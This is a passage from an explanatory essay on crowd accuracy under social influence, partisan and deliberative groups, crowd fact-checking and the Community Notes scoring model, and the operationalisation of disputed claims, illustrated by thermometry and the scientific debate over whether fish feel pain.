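where each error is the squared distance from the truth, and diversity is the average squared distance from the group's own average. Ann, Ben, Carla and Dan start with an average individual error of 850. Their group average is exactly right, so all 850 is diversity. If Ann's influence then brings them all to 76, diversity is zero and the group's error is 24², or 576. The group has become worse and its typical member better. In Zurich, diversity fell sharply while the group's error stayed about the same or fell slightly, so the students' individual answers must on average have improved.

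This matters for the comparison with Becker, Porter and Centola (2019), who seemed to find the opposite in *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*. They asked Americans factual questions that divide the parties, such as how much unemployment had changed under Barack Obama or the number of undocumented immigrants had changed in ten years. They put participants in all-Republican or all-Democratic groups and let them revise their answers after seeing other members' answers. According to George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think*, individual beliefs became 35 per cent more accurate. The two parties' answers also moved closer together, although no Republican had seen a Democrat's answer.

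The contrast with Lorenz and colleagues is partly due to the choice of measure, since the 35 per cent figure is for individuals. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* used a model fitted to similar experiments and predicted that sharing estimates would improve individual accuracy far more than collective accuracy. But convergence within each party cannot explain why the two parties moved towards each other, because if everyone moved to their own party's average, the gap between the averages would remain.

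A likely explanation is that people who know more change their answers less. Suppose the truth is 100 and three members of one party answer 100, 60 and 50. Their average is 70. If the person who knows the answer sticks with 100 and the other two move halfway to 70, the answers become 100, 65 and 60, and the average rises to 75. The other party may start with errors in the opposite direction and move towards 100 in the same way. Unequal influence helps a crowd when the people who are right have more of it. The Golub–Jackson condition leaves out this possibility because nobody in their model knows who is better informed.

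This result seems at odds with the like-minded groups in Colorado, which moved further apart on global warming and affirmative action. But those groups discussed political positions face to face, while these participants saw numbers and answered questions that had a correct figure. A group can hardly become more extreme about an unemployment rate when its best-informed members hold its estimate steady.

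### The shape of the first guesses

In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) tried to reconcile the conflicting results by reanalysing four earlier experiments, in which 2,885 participants in 99 groups answered 54 estimation questions. They proposed that whether influence helps depends on the pattern of the estimates before anyone sees another person's answer.

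If first guesses are spread evenly around the truth, their plain average is hard to beat, and giving anyone extra influence can only add that person's error. But real guesses are often lopsided, with most too low and a few far too high. If the truth is 198 and five people guess 100, 150, 200, 250 and 4,000, the average is 940. Suppose conversation gives one person, chosen at random, half of all the influence and divides the other half equally among all five. Four times out of five, that person is one of the four sensible guessers, and the group's estimate is between 520 and 595, which is still poor but much closer to the truth.

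The reanalysis supported this. Almaatouq and colleagues scored each question by how much better a lopsided curve fitted people's first guesses than a bell curve did. Groups were more likely to improve after interacting when those guesses were lopsided. When the guesses were closer to a bell curve, the more equal arrangement had the smaller error.

The method limits what this result shows in two ways. The researchers assumed that members of a group start with equal influence and that interaction can only make their influence less equal. They did not measure who influenced whom. Their theoretical results also cover how often an unequal group gets closer to the truth than an equal one, but not how large its errors are. In the fifth case in the example, the person who guessed 4,000 gains the influence and the group's estimate becomes 2,470. An insurer who would have to pay for that error might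 prefer the plain average, even though it is less accurate in the other four cases.

### Talking in small groups

These studies let people see answers but not argue. *Getting it right* (Burdea and Woon, 2025) allowed both. In the experiment, 250 students in Pittsburgh judged whether statements were true or false. Half of the 32 statements were about facts, mostly political ones, and half were claims by politicians such as Hillary Clinton and Marco Rubio. Students voted in groups of five, and each received a dollar if the majority was right. Some groups could first chat by text for up to three minutes, while others voted without chatting.

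The researchers called a statement easy if more than 60 per cent of the students had leaned towards the correct answer beforehand, and hard if fewer than 40 per cent had. The table shows how often the votes and the majority decisions were correct.

| Statement | Individual votes, no chat | Individual votes, chat | Group decisions, no chat | Group decisions, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 77% | 81% | 92% | 83% |
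| Medium | 52% | 57% | 52% | 56% |
| Hard | 33% | 44% | 22% | 44% |
| All | 52% | 60% | 53% | 60% |

Chat made individual votes more accurate at every level of difficulty but made group decisions on easy statements less accurate. Burdea and Woon did not expect this and suggest that talking may have spread doubt. The jury theorem gives a simpler explanation. If five independent voters are each right 77 per cent of the time, their majority is right 92 per cent of the time, which is what the silent groups achieved. But 65 to 70 per cent of the groups that chatted voted unanimously, compared with 15 to 20 per cent of the silent ones. Five people who vote the same way are about as accurate as one person, and in the table the chatting groups' decisions are about as accurate as their members' votes. On hard statements this loss of independence helps, because when voters are more likely to be wrong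 than right, a majority of independent voters is wrong even more often.

Some of the conversations contained real reasoning, with people citing the First Amendment or questioning what counted as free speech, but others did not. One group's entire discussion of the false statement that the number of unauthorised immigrants had risen since 2007 consisted of four people saying they thought it was true. Chat raised the groups' accuracy to 100 per cent on the statement that the 1896 Olympics took place in Rome, but lowered it to zero on the statement that 90 per cent of Americans wanted stronger background checks for gun sales.

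Splitting a crowd into small groups that don't communicate with each other can keep the benefit of discussion without losing independence. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017) tested this with a live audience of 5,180 people. They first answered questions on their own, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and then had a minute to agree on an answer in small groups. The average of a few groups' answers was more accurate than the average of a large crowd's individual answers. Members could correct each other's mistakes, and because the groups didn't influence each other, their remaining errors could still cancel out. In a public thread, everyone sees the same visible votes, so their errors are not independent and are less likely to cancel out.

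### Do people need to be paid to be accurate?

Lorenz, Becker, Burdea and their colleagues all rewarded correct answers. Nobody does this in an online argument, where a comment that pleases one's own side may be rewarded more than a correct one. The participants also mostly exchanged numbers or short anonymous messages, without profile pictures, slogans or insults. The experiments therefore show how well divided people can do when accuracy is the goal, which is better than they usually do.

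Financial incentives may not be decisive. *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives* tested 350 American crowd workers on 20 short messages about politically charged research findings, half of which the researchers had altered to be false. Some workers received a flat fee, and others could also earn ten cents for each message they classified correctly. The incentive did little to shift partisan belief. People who sincerely believe a false claim cannot classify it more accurately just because they are paid to.

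What people pass on may matter more. In *Network Segregation and the Propagation of Misinformation*, Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2023) recruited 1,992 Americans into online networks where they could share messages. In half of the networks, each person's contacts were evenly split between liberals and conservatives, and in the other half contacts shared the same politics. Linköping University's *Online echo chambers structurally favor the spreading of misinformation* reports that segregation helped false messages spread. In Becker's experiment, by contrast, one-party groups became more accurate. What participants could see may explain the difference. Someone who sees other people's numerical estimates can tell how far hers is from theirs and move towards them. A message reaches people only if someone chooses to share it, and in a one-party network few of the people who would have declined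 to share it receive it.

The form in which people share their judgments can also affect accuracy. In *Probabilistic social learning improves the public’s judgments of news veracity*, groups judged whether online content was true. Those that exchanged probabilities became more accurate than those that exchanged only "true" or "false", and their partisan differences shrank. A Republican who is 55 per cent sure that a story is true and a Democrat who is 45 per cent sure nearly agree, but they would give opposite answers if limited to "true" or "false".

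### Mixed teams on Wikipedia

On Wikipedia, the encyclopedia that anyone can edit, opponents have to produce one article together. Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019), in *The wisdom of polarized crowds*, analysed millions of edits and found that politically diverse teams of editors produced better articles than teams from one side or teams of moderates. Nautilus' *Wikipedia and the Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* puts the number of topics at 205,000. Shi and colleagues also found that the mixed teams had longer debates on the "talk pages", where editors argue about an article.

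The advantage over moderates suggests that the benefit comes from people with strong and opposed views checking each other, and not just from the absence of extremists. Wikipedia's rules probably help, since an editor who wants to keep a sentence has to find a published source for it, and an opponent has good reason to look that source up.

Shi and colleagues measured quality with Wikipedia's assessments, which are based on how readable, comprehensive and well sourced an article is. They did not check each claim, so a thorough article by a mixed team might rate highly and still contain an error both sides accept. The editors also chose their own topics and stayed only if they could tolerate the arguments, so the result does not show that pairing any two opponents would improve an article.

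### Fact-checking by a balanced crowd

Platforms have also tried using ordinary readers to judge whether posts are true. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) tested the idea on 207 news articles that Facebook's software had flagged for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article. Separately, 1,128 Americans each rated 20 of the articles after reading only the headline and opening lines. The researchers then averaged ratings from equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

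All three fact-checkers gave the same verdict on only 49.3 per cent of the articles, and they gave three different verdicts on 8.7 per cent. The correlation between their accuracy scores was 0.62, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none, and on political articles it was 0.56. When the headline came with its publisher's name, the average score from just eight laypeople correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.58, which was not significantly lower than the correlation between the fact-checkers. With 22 laypeople the correlation was 0.66.

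Shown one article that most fact-checkers had called true and one that they had not, a crowd of 26 rated the first higher 86 per cent of the time. It did better on articles where the fact-checkers were unanimous than on those where they disagreed.

These readers rated alone, without discussion. The researchers balanced the parties by the way they selected readers and averaged the ratings. This protects the average from a camp that turns out in large numbers, as camps do when a platform lets anyone vote.

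### How Community Notes works

Community Notes takes a different approach to the same problem. The social network X, then called Twitter, started it in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to a post, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful. In 2025 Meta began using a version of the system in the United States in place of professional fact-checkers.

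Stefan Wojcik and his colleagues at Twitter published the scoring method in 2022, in *Birdwatch*. The program counts a "helpful" rating as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. It then looks for the numbers that best predict every rating by this formula:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is a constant that reflects how generous ratings are across the whole system.
- i_u belongs to the rater, and is high for someone who finds most notes helpful.
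- f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints. If both are positive or both are negative, their product is positive and the predicted rating rises. If they have opposite signs, it falls.
- i_n belongs to the note, and measures how helpful raters find it once the other terms have accounted for their generosity and viewpoints. In the basic rule, a note appears if i_n is at least 0.40.

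The program infers the viewpoint scale from the pattern of ratings, without labels for who is liberal or conservative. The scale therefore captures whichever division best explains the ratings.

Suppose μ is 0.3, no rater is unusually generous, and there are two camps with viewpoints of +0.8 and −0.8. Ninety raters from the first camp rate a note 1 and ten from the second rate it 0, so its average rating is 0.9. The formula reproduces these ratings exactly with f_n = 0.625 and i_n = 0.2, since 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.625 = 0. The note fails because its i_n is too low. A second note that averages 0.8 in each camp has f_n = 0 and i_n = 0.5, so it passes despite its lower average. The first note would still fail if another 900 raters from the first camp rated it 1.

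The program also penalises large values, and the penalty on i_n and i_u is five times as heavy as on the viewpoint terms. When either quality or shared viewpoint could explain a note's ratings, the program therefore attributes them mostly to viewpoint. A note needs a good number of ratings from both sides before i_n can reach 0.40.

By 2025 X had added several steps to this basic method, including separate versions of the model for some regions and subjects. It also ignored raters whose past ratings had matched the eventual outcome less than about two thirds of the time. This filter keeps out careless and malicious raters, but it also removes people who often disagree with the outcome, even with good reason.

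### The notes that nobody sees

The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research organisation, examined 1.76 million notes written between January 2021 and March 2025 and reported that more than 90 per cent had not reached the public. Among notes in English, the share that reached the public fell from 9.5 per cent in 2023 to 4.9 per cent in early 2025. Some of the unpublished notes were bad, and many received too few ratings for the program to assess, so the 90 per cent figure does not measure disagreement between camps.

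In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, looked at 283 misleading posts on X about the American election for which volunteers had proposed a note that the group considered accurate. X did not show the note to all users in 209 cases, or 74 per cent.

A strict requirement for cross-camp agreement makes this hard to avoid. When unemployment really has fallen, the government's supporter in the earlier example says so 90 per cent of the time and its opponent 50 per cent of the time. Both say so only 45 per cent of the time, so the true claim fails to get their joint support more often than not. Readers who assume that a post without a note is accurate will often be misled, especially on subjects where the camps are furthest apart.

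The notes that do appear reduce sharing. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025), Slaughter and colleagues estimated that reposts fell by 46 per cent after a note appeared. Over a post's whole life they fell by only about 12 per cent, because much of the sharing had happened before the camps agreed.

### What these tests measure

A high i_n means that people with different viewpoints found a note helpful. They may have done so because it is true, but also because it is clear or polite, or because it links to a familiar source. Raters from both camps can also share a mistake. If nearly all of them live in one country, for example, a note that flatters that country could get a high i_n even if it is false.

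There is some reassuring agreement between displayed notes and outside experts. Allen, Desai and colleagues (2024) checked 205 displayed notes about Covid vaccines and judged 97.5 per cent of them entirely accurate. The sample covers only one medical subject, and because it includes only displayed notes, it provides little information about accurate notes that were not displayed.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) found that Community Notes had flagged as misleading 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats, although Republicans were not meaningfully overrepresented among X's users. Because a note needs support across viewpoints, the gap is hard to attribute to raters from one party. It could still partly reflect which posts volunteers choose to write notes about, since the formula only determines which notes appear.

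Researchers often test a crowd by comparing it with professional fact-checkers, but the fact-checkers' verdict is itself a kind of agreement. In the study of Facebook articles, no crowd could have matched all three fact-checkers on every article, because the three did not always agree with each other. Burdea and Woon used only claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had rated plainly true or false, and told students that they would earn the dollar for matching its verdict, so a student who correctly disagreed with PolitiFact would have been counted as wrong.

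A fact-checker's verdict is still more than just another opinion. The fact-checkers had researched each article, while the crowd had read a headline, and a verdict deserves more trust when it comes with evidence that a doubter can look up. PolitiFact's ruling on background checks concerned the share of Americans who supported them, so anyone who distrusts the ruling can check the opinion polls. Lorenz and colleagues did not need a panel, because they compared their students' estimates with the number of murders that Switzerland had registered.

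## Operationalisation: making a disputed claim checkable

Swiss officials had counted the murders, but in many disputes nobody has counted anything, and the two sides have not agreed what to count. Someone who writes that a government has ruined the economy can dismiss any figures by saying he meant something else. If he writes that unemployment was higher in the government's last month than in its first, readers can check. Replacing the first claim with the second is an example of operationalisation, which means stating which observation or measurement will count for or against a claim.

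### Bridgman's proposal

The American physicist Percy Bridgman gave the idea its strongest form in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), his reasons were partly practical. At Harvard he produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before, and every existing gauge broke down. He could not say what pressure he had reached until he had invented a way to measure it. Albert Einstein's special theory of relativity had also impressed him, because it showed that physicists had long talked about distant events happening at the same time without specifying how to tell whether they did.

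Bridgman concluded that a concept means no more than the procedure people use to measure it: "the concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". He accepted that different procedures therefore define different concepts. People measure a football pitch with a ruler and the distance to the Moon by timing a beam of light, so "length" is, strictly, two concepts. He let scientists keep one word for both as long as the two procedures gave the same numbers wherever both would work. He also held that a question has meaning only if some operation could answer it. Read strictly, this makes it meaningless to ask whether the North Sea held an odd number of fish at noon yesterday, although most people would say they understand the question but can't answer it.

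By the middle of the century most philosophers had rejected Bridgman's rule as a theory of meaning. If a procedure defines a concept, the procedure can never be wrong. For example, if "intelligence" simply means the score on a certain test, nobody can ask whether the test measures intelligence, which is usually what its critics want to know. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that the rule would also fragment science, with a separate concept of temperature for every kind of thermometer. The physicist Henry Margenau argued that the rule excludes almost nothing if "operation" covers calculating with pencil and paper, and too much if it covers only laboratory procedures. Bridgman admitted in 1938 that his statement went too far when taken out of context, and in 1953 he told a conference that he felt he had created a Frankenstein.

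Scientists dropped operationalism as a theory of meaning but kept using operational definitions. The psychologist Edward Tolman, for example, measured a rat's hunger by the time since it had last eaten. He did not deny that hunger is a feeling, but he needed something he could control in an experiment. The philosopher Uljana Feest describes such definitions as partial and temporary, because the researcher states only which signs she will treat as evidence for now. Someone can likewise use unemployment figures as evidence of hardship without claiming that unemployment is all that hardship means.

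### How to check the first thermometer

People who treat a definition as provisional need a way to tell when to revise it, which is difficult if they have no better measure to compare it with. The philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang works through this problem in *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

A mercury thermometer shows how far mercury has expanded. To read this as a temperature, one has to assume that mercury expands by the same amount for each degree. Testing the assumption would mean heating mercury one degree at a time and measuring its volume, but one needs a thermometer to know when the temperature has risen by a degree. Using another liquid doesn't help, because other liquids give different readings. If mercury, alcohol and water thermometers all read 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, then when the mercury reads 50, the alcohol reads about 44 and the water about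 26. At most one of the three liquids expands evenly.

In the eighteenth century the Genevan scientist Jean-André De Luc tried to pick the right thermometer liquid by mixing equal weights of water at known points on the scale and seeing which thermometer read the halfway value. Mercury came closest. But the mixture is exactly halfway only if water needs the same amount of heat for every degree, and checking that also requires a thermometer.

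In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without assuming anything about heat. He checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other, since one temperature cannot have two values. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass differed by several degrees at around 350°C. Air thermometers agreed closely, even when he filled them with air at different densities. He adopted the air thermometer as his standard but did not claim to have proved that air expands evenly. Instruments that agree can still all be wrong, just as the physicists who reported seeing N-rays agreed with each other and were wrong.

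Regnault's comparisons were one step in a long process of correction, which Chang calls epistemic iteration. People began with their sense of hot and cold, and trusted the first instruments because they roughly matched it. Then they used the instruments to correct the sense. In John Locke's example, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, someone holds one hand in ice water and the other in hot water, then puts both into a bucket of tepid water, which feels hot to the first hand and cold to the second. Anyone with a thermometer will say that the hands are misleading. Better thermometers later corrected the early ones. In the middle of the nineteenth century William Thomson, the future Lord Kelvin, used a theory of heat to define temperature without relying on any particular substance, and physicists could then estimate how inaccurate even the air thermometer was.

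Extending a measure beyond the range where it has been tested is riskier. The English potter Josiah Wedgwood wanted to know the temperature of kilns hot enough to boil mercury, so he measured how much pieces of clay shrank in them. He assumed that the shrinkage was proportional to the temperature above red heat. He converted his scale to Fahrenheit using a piece of silver, whose expansion he could measure at both the top of the mercury scale and the bottom of his own. This gave 21,877°F for one of his furnaces, more than twice as hot as the surface of the Sun.

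The chemist John Daniell could tell from everyday experience with fire, without a thermometer, that Wedgwood's figures were wrong. Wedgwood put the melting point of silver at more than 4,700°F, about four and a half times the temperature of red heat. But every chemist who had ruined a silver crucible knew that silver melts soon after it glows bright red, with little extra fuel. Its melting point is 1,763°F. Daniell could object because heat has many familiar connections with fuel, time and melting. If Wedgwood had followed Bridgman strictly, "clay temperature" would have been a new concept with no such connections, and nobody could have said that he had measured it badly.

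The sociologist Harry Collins thought that circles like the one in thermometry were common in science. His main case was the 1970s dispute over gravitational waves (summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Physicists needed to know that a detector gave correct results to tell whether it worked, but they needed a working detector to know which results were correct. Collins concluded that careers and social interests help to end such disputes. Allan Franklin, a physicist who became a philosopher of science, answered that physicists end them with reasons, by calibrating their equipment and ruling out sources of error. Later events favour Franklin. In 2015 two American detectors about 3,000 kilometres apart recorded the same signal within a few milliseconds of each other, after physicists had checked how the equipment responded to tiny movements of known size.

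### Construct validity

Psychologists face the same difficulty with anxiety or intelligence, and they have no physical standard like melting silver to check their measures against. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl considered how to validate a test when no accepted standard exists. They called the attribute behind the test a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to measure.

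Cronbach and Meehl proposed working out what else should be true if a test measures its construct, and then checking. If a questionnaire measures anxiety, people waiting for surgery should score higher than people waiting for a bus, scores should fall after treatment that is known to calm people, and reading slowly should not in itself raise a person's score. Each prediction could fail, so its success gives some reason to trust the questionnaire. When a prediction does fail, at least three things could be at fault: the test, the theory of anxiety or the design of the experiment. Two people can therefore blame different things for the same failure, but they now have something definite to investigate.

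### Turning fish pain into markers

The dispute over whether fish feel pain is about construct validity. Both sides take pain to be a feeling and distinguish it from nociception, the nervous system's detection of damage, which can occur without any feeling. The neuroscientist Brian Key, the best-known advocate of the view that fish do not feel pain, gives the example of people whose spinal cords are completely severed (*Fish do not feel pain and its implications for understanding phenomenal consciousness*, 2014). Their legs still pull away from a harmful stimulus, although they feel nothing there.

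Since nobody can observe a fish's feelings, researchers ask what pain would lead a fish to do that a reflex would not. *Potential Pain in Fish and Decapods* (2021) defines a reflex as a short-term reaction that takes no account of the animal's other needs. If an injured fish gives up food, or accepts a cost to reach a place where it once had relief, something more than a reflex is going on. Rey Planellas, Saraiva and colleagues (2026), in *Fish welfare in a changing world*, review the evidence, and most of it falls under five markers:

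- Fish have nerve endings that respond to damaging pressure, heat and chemicals, and the signals reach the forebrain.
- An injury changes a fish's behaviour for longer than a reflex would last.
- Painkillers reduce these changes.
- Fish learn to avoid a signal that comes before an electric shock.
- Fish weigh the harm against other needs, such as hunger or company.

### The trout experiments

In 2003 Lynne Sneddon, Victoria Braithwaite and Michael Gentle recorded signals from nerve cells that serve the heads of rainbow trout. They found 58 receptors and classified 22 of them as nociceptors, which respond to damage. They also injected irritants into the lips of some trout and watched how the fish behaved.

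A companion paper, *The Evidence for Pain in Fish* (Sneddon, 2003), added a painkiller. Sneddon trained 25 trout to come to a feeding ring when a light went on, then divided them into five groups of five. One group received an injection of weak acetic acid in the lips, and another received the acid and morphine. Three control groups received salt water in the lips, morphine alone, or no injection. Sneddon anaesthetised all the fish for the procedure. After half an hour's recovery, she filmed or watched each fish for 15 minutes, switched on the light and offered food, and repeated this until the fish ate. The table gives the averages.

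| Group | Minutes before eating | Gill beats per minute | Rocking per minute | Lip rubbing per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three control groups | about 80 | about 67 | none | none |
| Acid | about 170 | 93 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Acid and morphine | about 80 | about 67 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

Before treatment, all the fish averaged about 52 gill beats per minute. The fish that received only acid rocked from side to side on the gravel and rubbed their lips against the gravel and the tank walls, which no control fish did. The salt-water injections show that the needle was not responsible, and the morphine removed most of the effect.

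The study used only five fish per group, and the paper does not mention any precaution to keep the observer from knowing which fish had received acid. The tests comparing breathing before and after treatment have the degrees of freedom expected for eight fish per group, not five. The stated morphine dose works out at three grams per kilogram of fish, tens of thousands of times the usual human dose by weight, so it is either a misprint or enormous. A dose that large might simply have stupefied the fish, but the fish that received it swam about as much as the others and started eating again as soon as the controls did, which counts against that explanation.

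Sneddon also measured how much the fish swam and how long they spent under cover, and the acid made no detectable difference to either. A researcher who had chosen only these two measures would have reported no sign of pain.

Another trout experiment, *Novel Object Test*, measured the fish's attention. Healthy trout keep away from an unfamiliar object. After morphine, acid-injected fish kept away much as the control fish did, which suggests that the acid had been distracting them. Sneddon's group carried out much of this early work. The feeding times and gill rates in the two papers from 2003 are so similar that both may describe some of the same fish, so the papers should not count as two independent results.

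### The objection from missing brain structures

Rose, in *A critique of the paper*, dismissed the first trout study as flawed and denied that it contained any legitimate evidence of pain. Key developed the sceptical case into a general argument:

1. In humans, feeling pain depends on the cortex, the folded outer part of the forebrain.
2. The cortex can produce feelings because of how it is built. It has separate areas for different senses, maps of the body, layers, small columns of cells, and strong connections in both directions between areas.
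3. A vertebrate without these features, or something that does the same job, cannot feel pain.
4. The forebrain of a fish has no layers, seems to process sensory information diffusely, and shows no sign of the columns.
5. So fish most probably do not feel pain.

Key also disputed the markers one by one. Fish still flee from nets and electric shocks after researchers remove their forebrain, and many still learn to avoid a shock, though more slowly. Fish that have lost their tail fin keep swimming against a current, whereas an animal in pain ought to protect the injury. On painkillers, he relied on experiments with rats. A rat will shake and lick a paw injected with an irritant, even after surgeons have disconnected its forebrain. Morphine reduces this behaviour in intact rats but not in the operated ones, so in rats it seems to work through the forebrain, where Key thinks feelings arise. Nobody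 had shown where morphine works in trout. If it only quietens signals in the spinal cord, we cannot infer what a trout feels from the fact that it stops rubbing its lips.

Most of Key's critics attacked the third step. Elwood (2016), in *A single strand of argument with unfounded conclusion*, compared pain with vision. Many animals see well with eyes and nervous systems completely different from ours, so we can't infer from human anatomy that an ability requires one particular kind of brain. Key allows for this in birds, which he thinks can feel pain because regions of their unlayered forebrains work like the layers of a cortex. The disagreement is then about whether any part of a fish's brain works this way too. Rey Planellas and colleagues think that one could. They describe the outer part of the fish forebrain as the counterpart of the mammalian cortex, and report that it handles memory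 and emotional learning. Brown (2016), in *Fish pain*, adds that because people use the cortex for learning, Key's reasoning would also prove that fish cannot learn, which they plainly do.

Key (2016) restated his argument in *Why fish do not feel pain*. By Brown's count, 34 commentaries followed, and only three supported him. Key replied that "science does not prevail by popular opinion", and he is right that the count does not settle the question by itself. Many commentators were invited, and some thought only that his argument was bad or that the question was still open. But they came from several disciplines, and the reasons they gave, especially the examples of birds and vision, are harder to dismiss than their number. People also cite head counts online. In *fish feel pain*, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum answered a semi-viral essay denying fish pain by first noting that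 most consciousness researchers had rejected its arguments, and then going through the evidence.

### Where the evidence stands in 2026

The evidence that some fish detect damage, and respond to it in ways that go beyond reflexes, is now strong. Rey Planellas and colleagues nevertheless call knowledge of fish pain relatively limited, because researchers have repeated very few of the studies in other species or settings. There are around 30,000 species of fish, and researchers have studied only a handful. A European Food Safety Authority panel, quoted in *Fish Welfare in Recirculating Aquaculture Systems (RAS)* (2026), was similarly cautious, judging that the science gives some grounds for assuming that the brains of certain fish species could produce pain and fear.

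The sceptics maintain their position in *Reasons to Be Skeptical about Sentience and Pain in Fishes* (Diggles, Arlinghaus and colleagues, 2024), which argues that animal welfare laws should use only criteria that scientists have validated. Its 20 authors include Key and Rose. Steven Cooke, a Canadian biologist, signed both that paper and the 2026 review, so the two camps are less separate than they look.

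These markers all support the claim that a fish's response to injury is complex and lasting, and that it involves learning and the weighing of needs. Researchers still have to infer that the fish feels anything. Sneddon made this inference when she concluded that the trout had met the criteria for pain. She had adopted a definition of pain as an unpleasant sensory experience that causes protective reactions and disturbs normal behaviour. She observed the reactions and the disturbance, but her instruments could not record the experience.

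How much the markers should change anyone's mind depends on how likely they would be in a fish that felt nothing. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that fish feel pain, and that a painkiller would calm an injured fish 90 per cent of the time if they do and 60 per cent of the time if they do not. One such result should raise her estimate to 60 per cent. Five independent markers of the same strength would raise it to 88 per cent. But a single unconscious mechanism in the fish's brain might produce all five, in which case the later markers would add little and she should stay near 60 per cent. Someone who started at 10 per cent would reach 46 per cent even with five independent markers. Much of the disagreement between Key and his critics is about these numbers, though they rarely state them.

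People face a milder version of the problem with each other. Nobody can feel another person's headache, but people can say that their head hurts, and doctors can compare these reports with behaviour, brain activity and the effect of drugs. Researchers rely on these markers because they have been checked against human reports, and then extend them to rats, birds and trout, as Wedgwood extended his scale beyond the range of mercury. Later instruments could check the temperature of Wedgwood's furnace directly, but no fish will ever report its pain, which is why *Changing priorities about protective shelters* (2025) calls absolute certainty about animal pain impossible and recommends testing predictions instead.

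### Three ways operationalisation goes wrong

A precise definition can change the question being asked. In the 1930s the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens proposed that, for the purposes of science, to experience something is to react to it in a discriminating way. By that definition fish certainly feel pain, but so do the leg of a person with a severed spinal cord and a zebrafish embryo that twitches when touched, even though its forebrain has not yet formed. The question becomes easy to answer because the definition replaces whether something feels pain with whether it reacts in a discriminating way.

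Official statistics can do the same. If a town has 90 people in work and 10 looking for it, unemployment is 10 per cent. If five of the ten give up looking, they no longer count as unemployed, and the rate falls to 5 out of 95, or 5.3 per cent, although nobody has found a job. The figure is correct, but it will mislead anyone who wants to know whether the townspeople are better off.

The town also shows how each camp can pick a measure that suits it. The mayor's supporters will quote the fall in unemployment, and her opponents will point out that the number of people in work has not changed. In the fish dispute, Sneddon complained that James Rose had defined pain in terms of a neocortex, the layered cortex of mammals, which ruled out fish before anyone ran an experiment. Sceptics can answer that an animal without feelings might also show the behaviours on her own list. Opponents can reduce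 this problem by agreeing on the measure before they see the result. If they choose afterwards, each side will tend to think the measure that favours it is the natural one.

Researchers who share the same data and hypothesis can still reach different answers. Nate Breznau and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty*. They gave 161 researchers in 73 teams the same international survey data and asked them to test the claim that immigration reduces public support for social policies. Survey respondents had said whether governments should be responsible for such things as jobs, health care and pensions. The teams worked independently and submitted 1,253 usable estimates. About 25 per cent showed a statistically significant negative effect of immigration on support, 17 per cent a significant positive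 effect, and 58 per cent no significant effect. The teams reported 89 conclusions, as some reported more than one. They rejected the hypothesis in 54, supported it in 23, and judged that the data could not test it in 12.

Breznau and colleagues then recorded every analytical decision they could identify, such as which countries to include and how to measure immigration. Together with the researchers' expertise and prior beliefs, these decisions explained less than 5 per cent of the variation in the estimates. No two teams made the same set of major choices. Someone could have quoted any of about 320 estimates to argue that immigration erodes support for welfare, or any of about 210 to argue the opposite.

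George Borjas and Breznau reanalysed the same experiment in *Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* (2024). They found that teams of researchers who favoured immigration tended to report more positive effects on support for welfare, and teams who opposed it more negative ones. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a bias can shift the average while explaining only a little of the total variation.

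This does limit what checkable claims can achieve, but part of the problem is that the hypothesis was loosely stated. "Immigration" could mean the share of foreign-born residents or the number who arrived last year, and "support" could mean the answers to any of several questions. If the teams had fixed these choices in advance, they would have disagreed less but answered a narrower question. Estimating the effect of immigration across dozens of countries leaves far more room for such choices than looking up whether 54 is more than 23.

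### What can be measured about eating fish

Someone who asks whether it is wrong to eat fish is asking several questions at once, and researchers can make progress on some of them.

| Part of the question | What researchers could measure | What measurement leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Do fish feel pain? | The markers described above | Whether the markers reveal a feeling |
| How long does a caught fish suffer? | The time until it loses consciousness | Whether it suffers during that time |
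| Who depends on fish? | Diets and incomes with and without fishing | How much this need should count |
| Does death harm a fish? | Whether it can anticipate the future | Whether something can lose by dying without knowing it |
| Do people think it is wrong? | Answers to a survey | Whether they are right |

A precise estimate can make the step in the last column easy to miss. *The EU Could Use 680,000 More Fishes in Chemical Tests*, from the campaigning newsletter HERBIVORE CLUB (2026), cites a study estimating that a rainbow trout suffocating in air may endure between 1.9 and 21.7 minutes of moderate to intense pain. The range reflects uncertainty about how long the pain lasts. A reader who accepts Key's argument would say the right figure is zero, and more precise timing would not change his mind.

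Experiments alone cannot turn these answers into a verdict, because a verdict also requires an ethical principle, as Rey Planellas and colleagues point out. Utilitarians weigh the harm to fish against the benefit to people. Defenders of animal rights hold that fish have a right not to be harmed, whatever the benefit. Others think we owe more to animals we have captured or bred than to wild ones, so we may have to treat a farmed salmon differently from a wild cod. Philosophers also disagree about painless killing. Some say that a fish with no concept of death has no preference for staying alive, while others say that killing it takes away every good thing it would have experienced.

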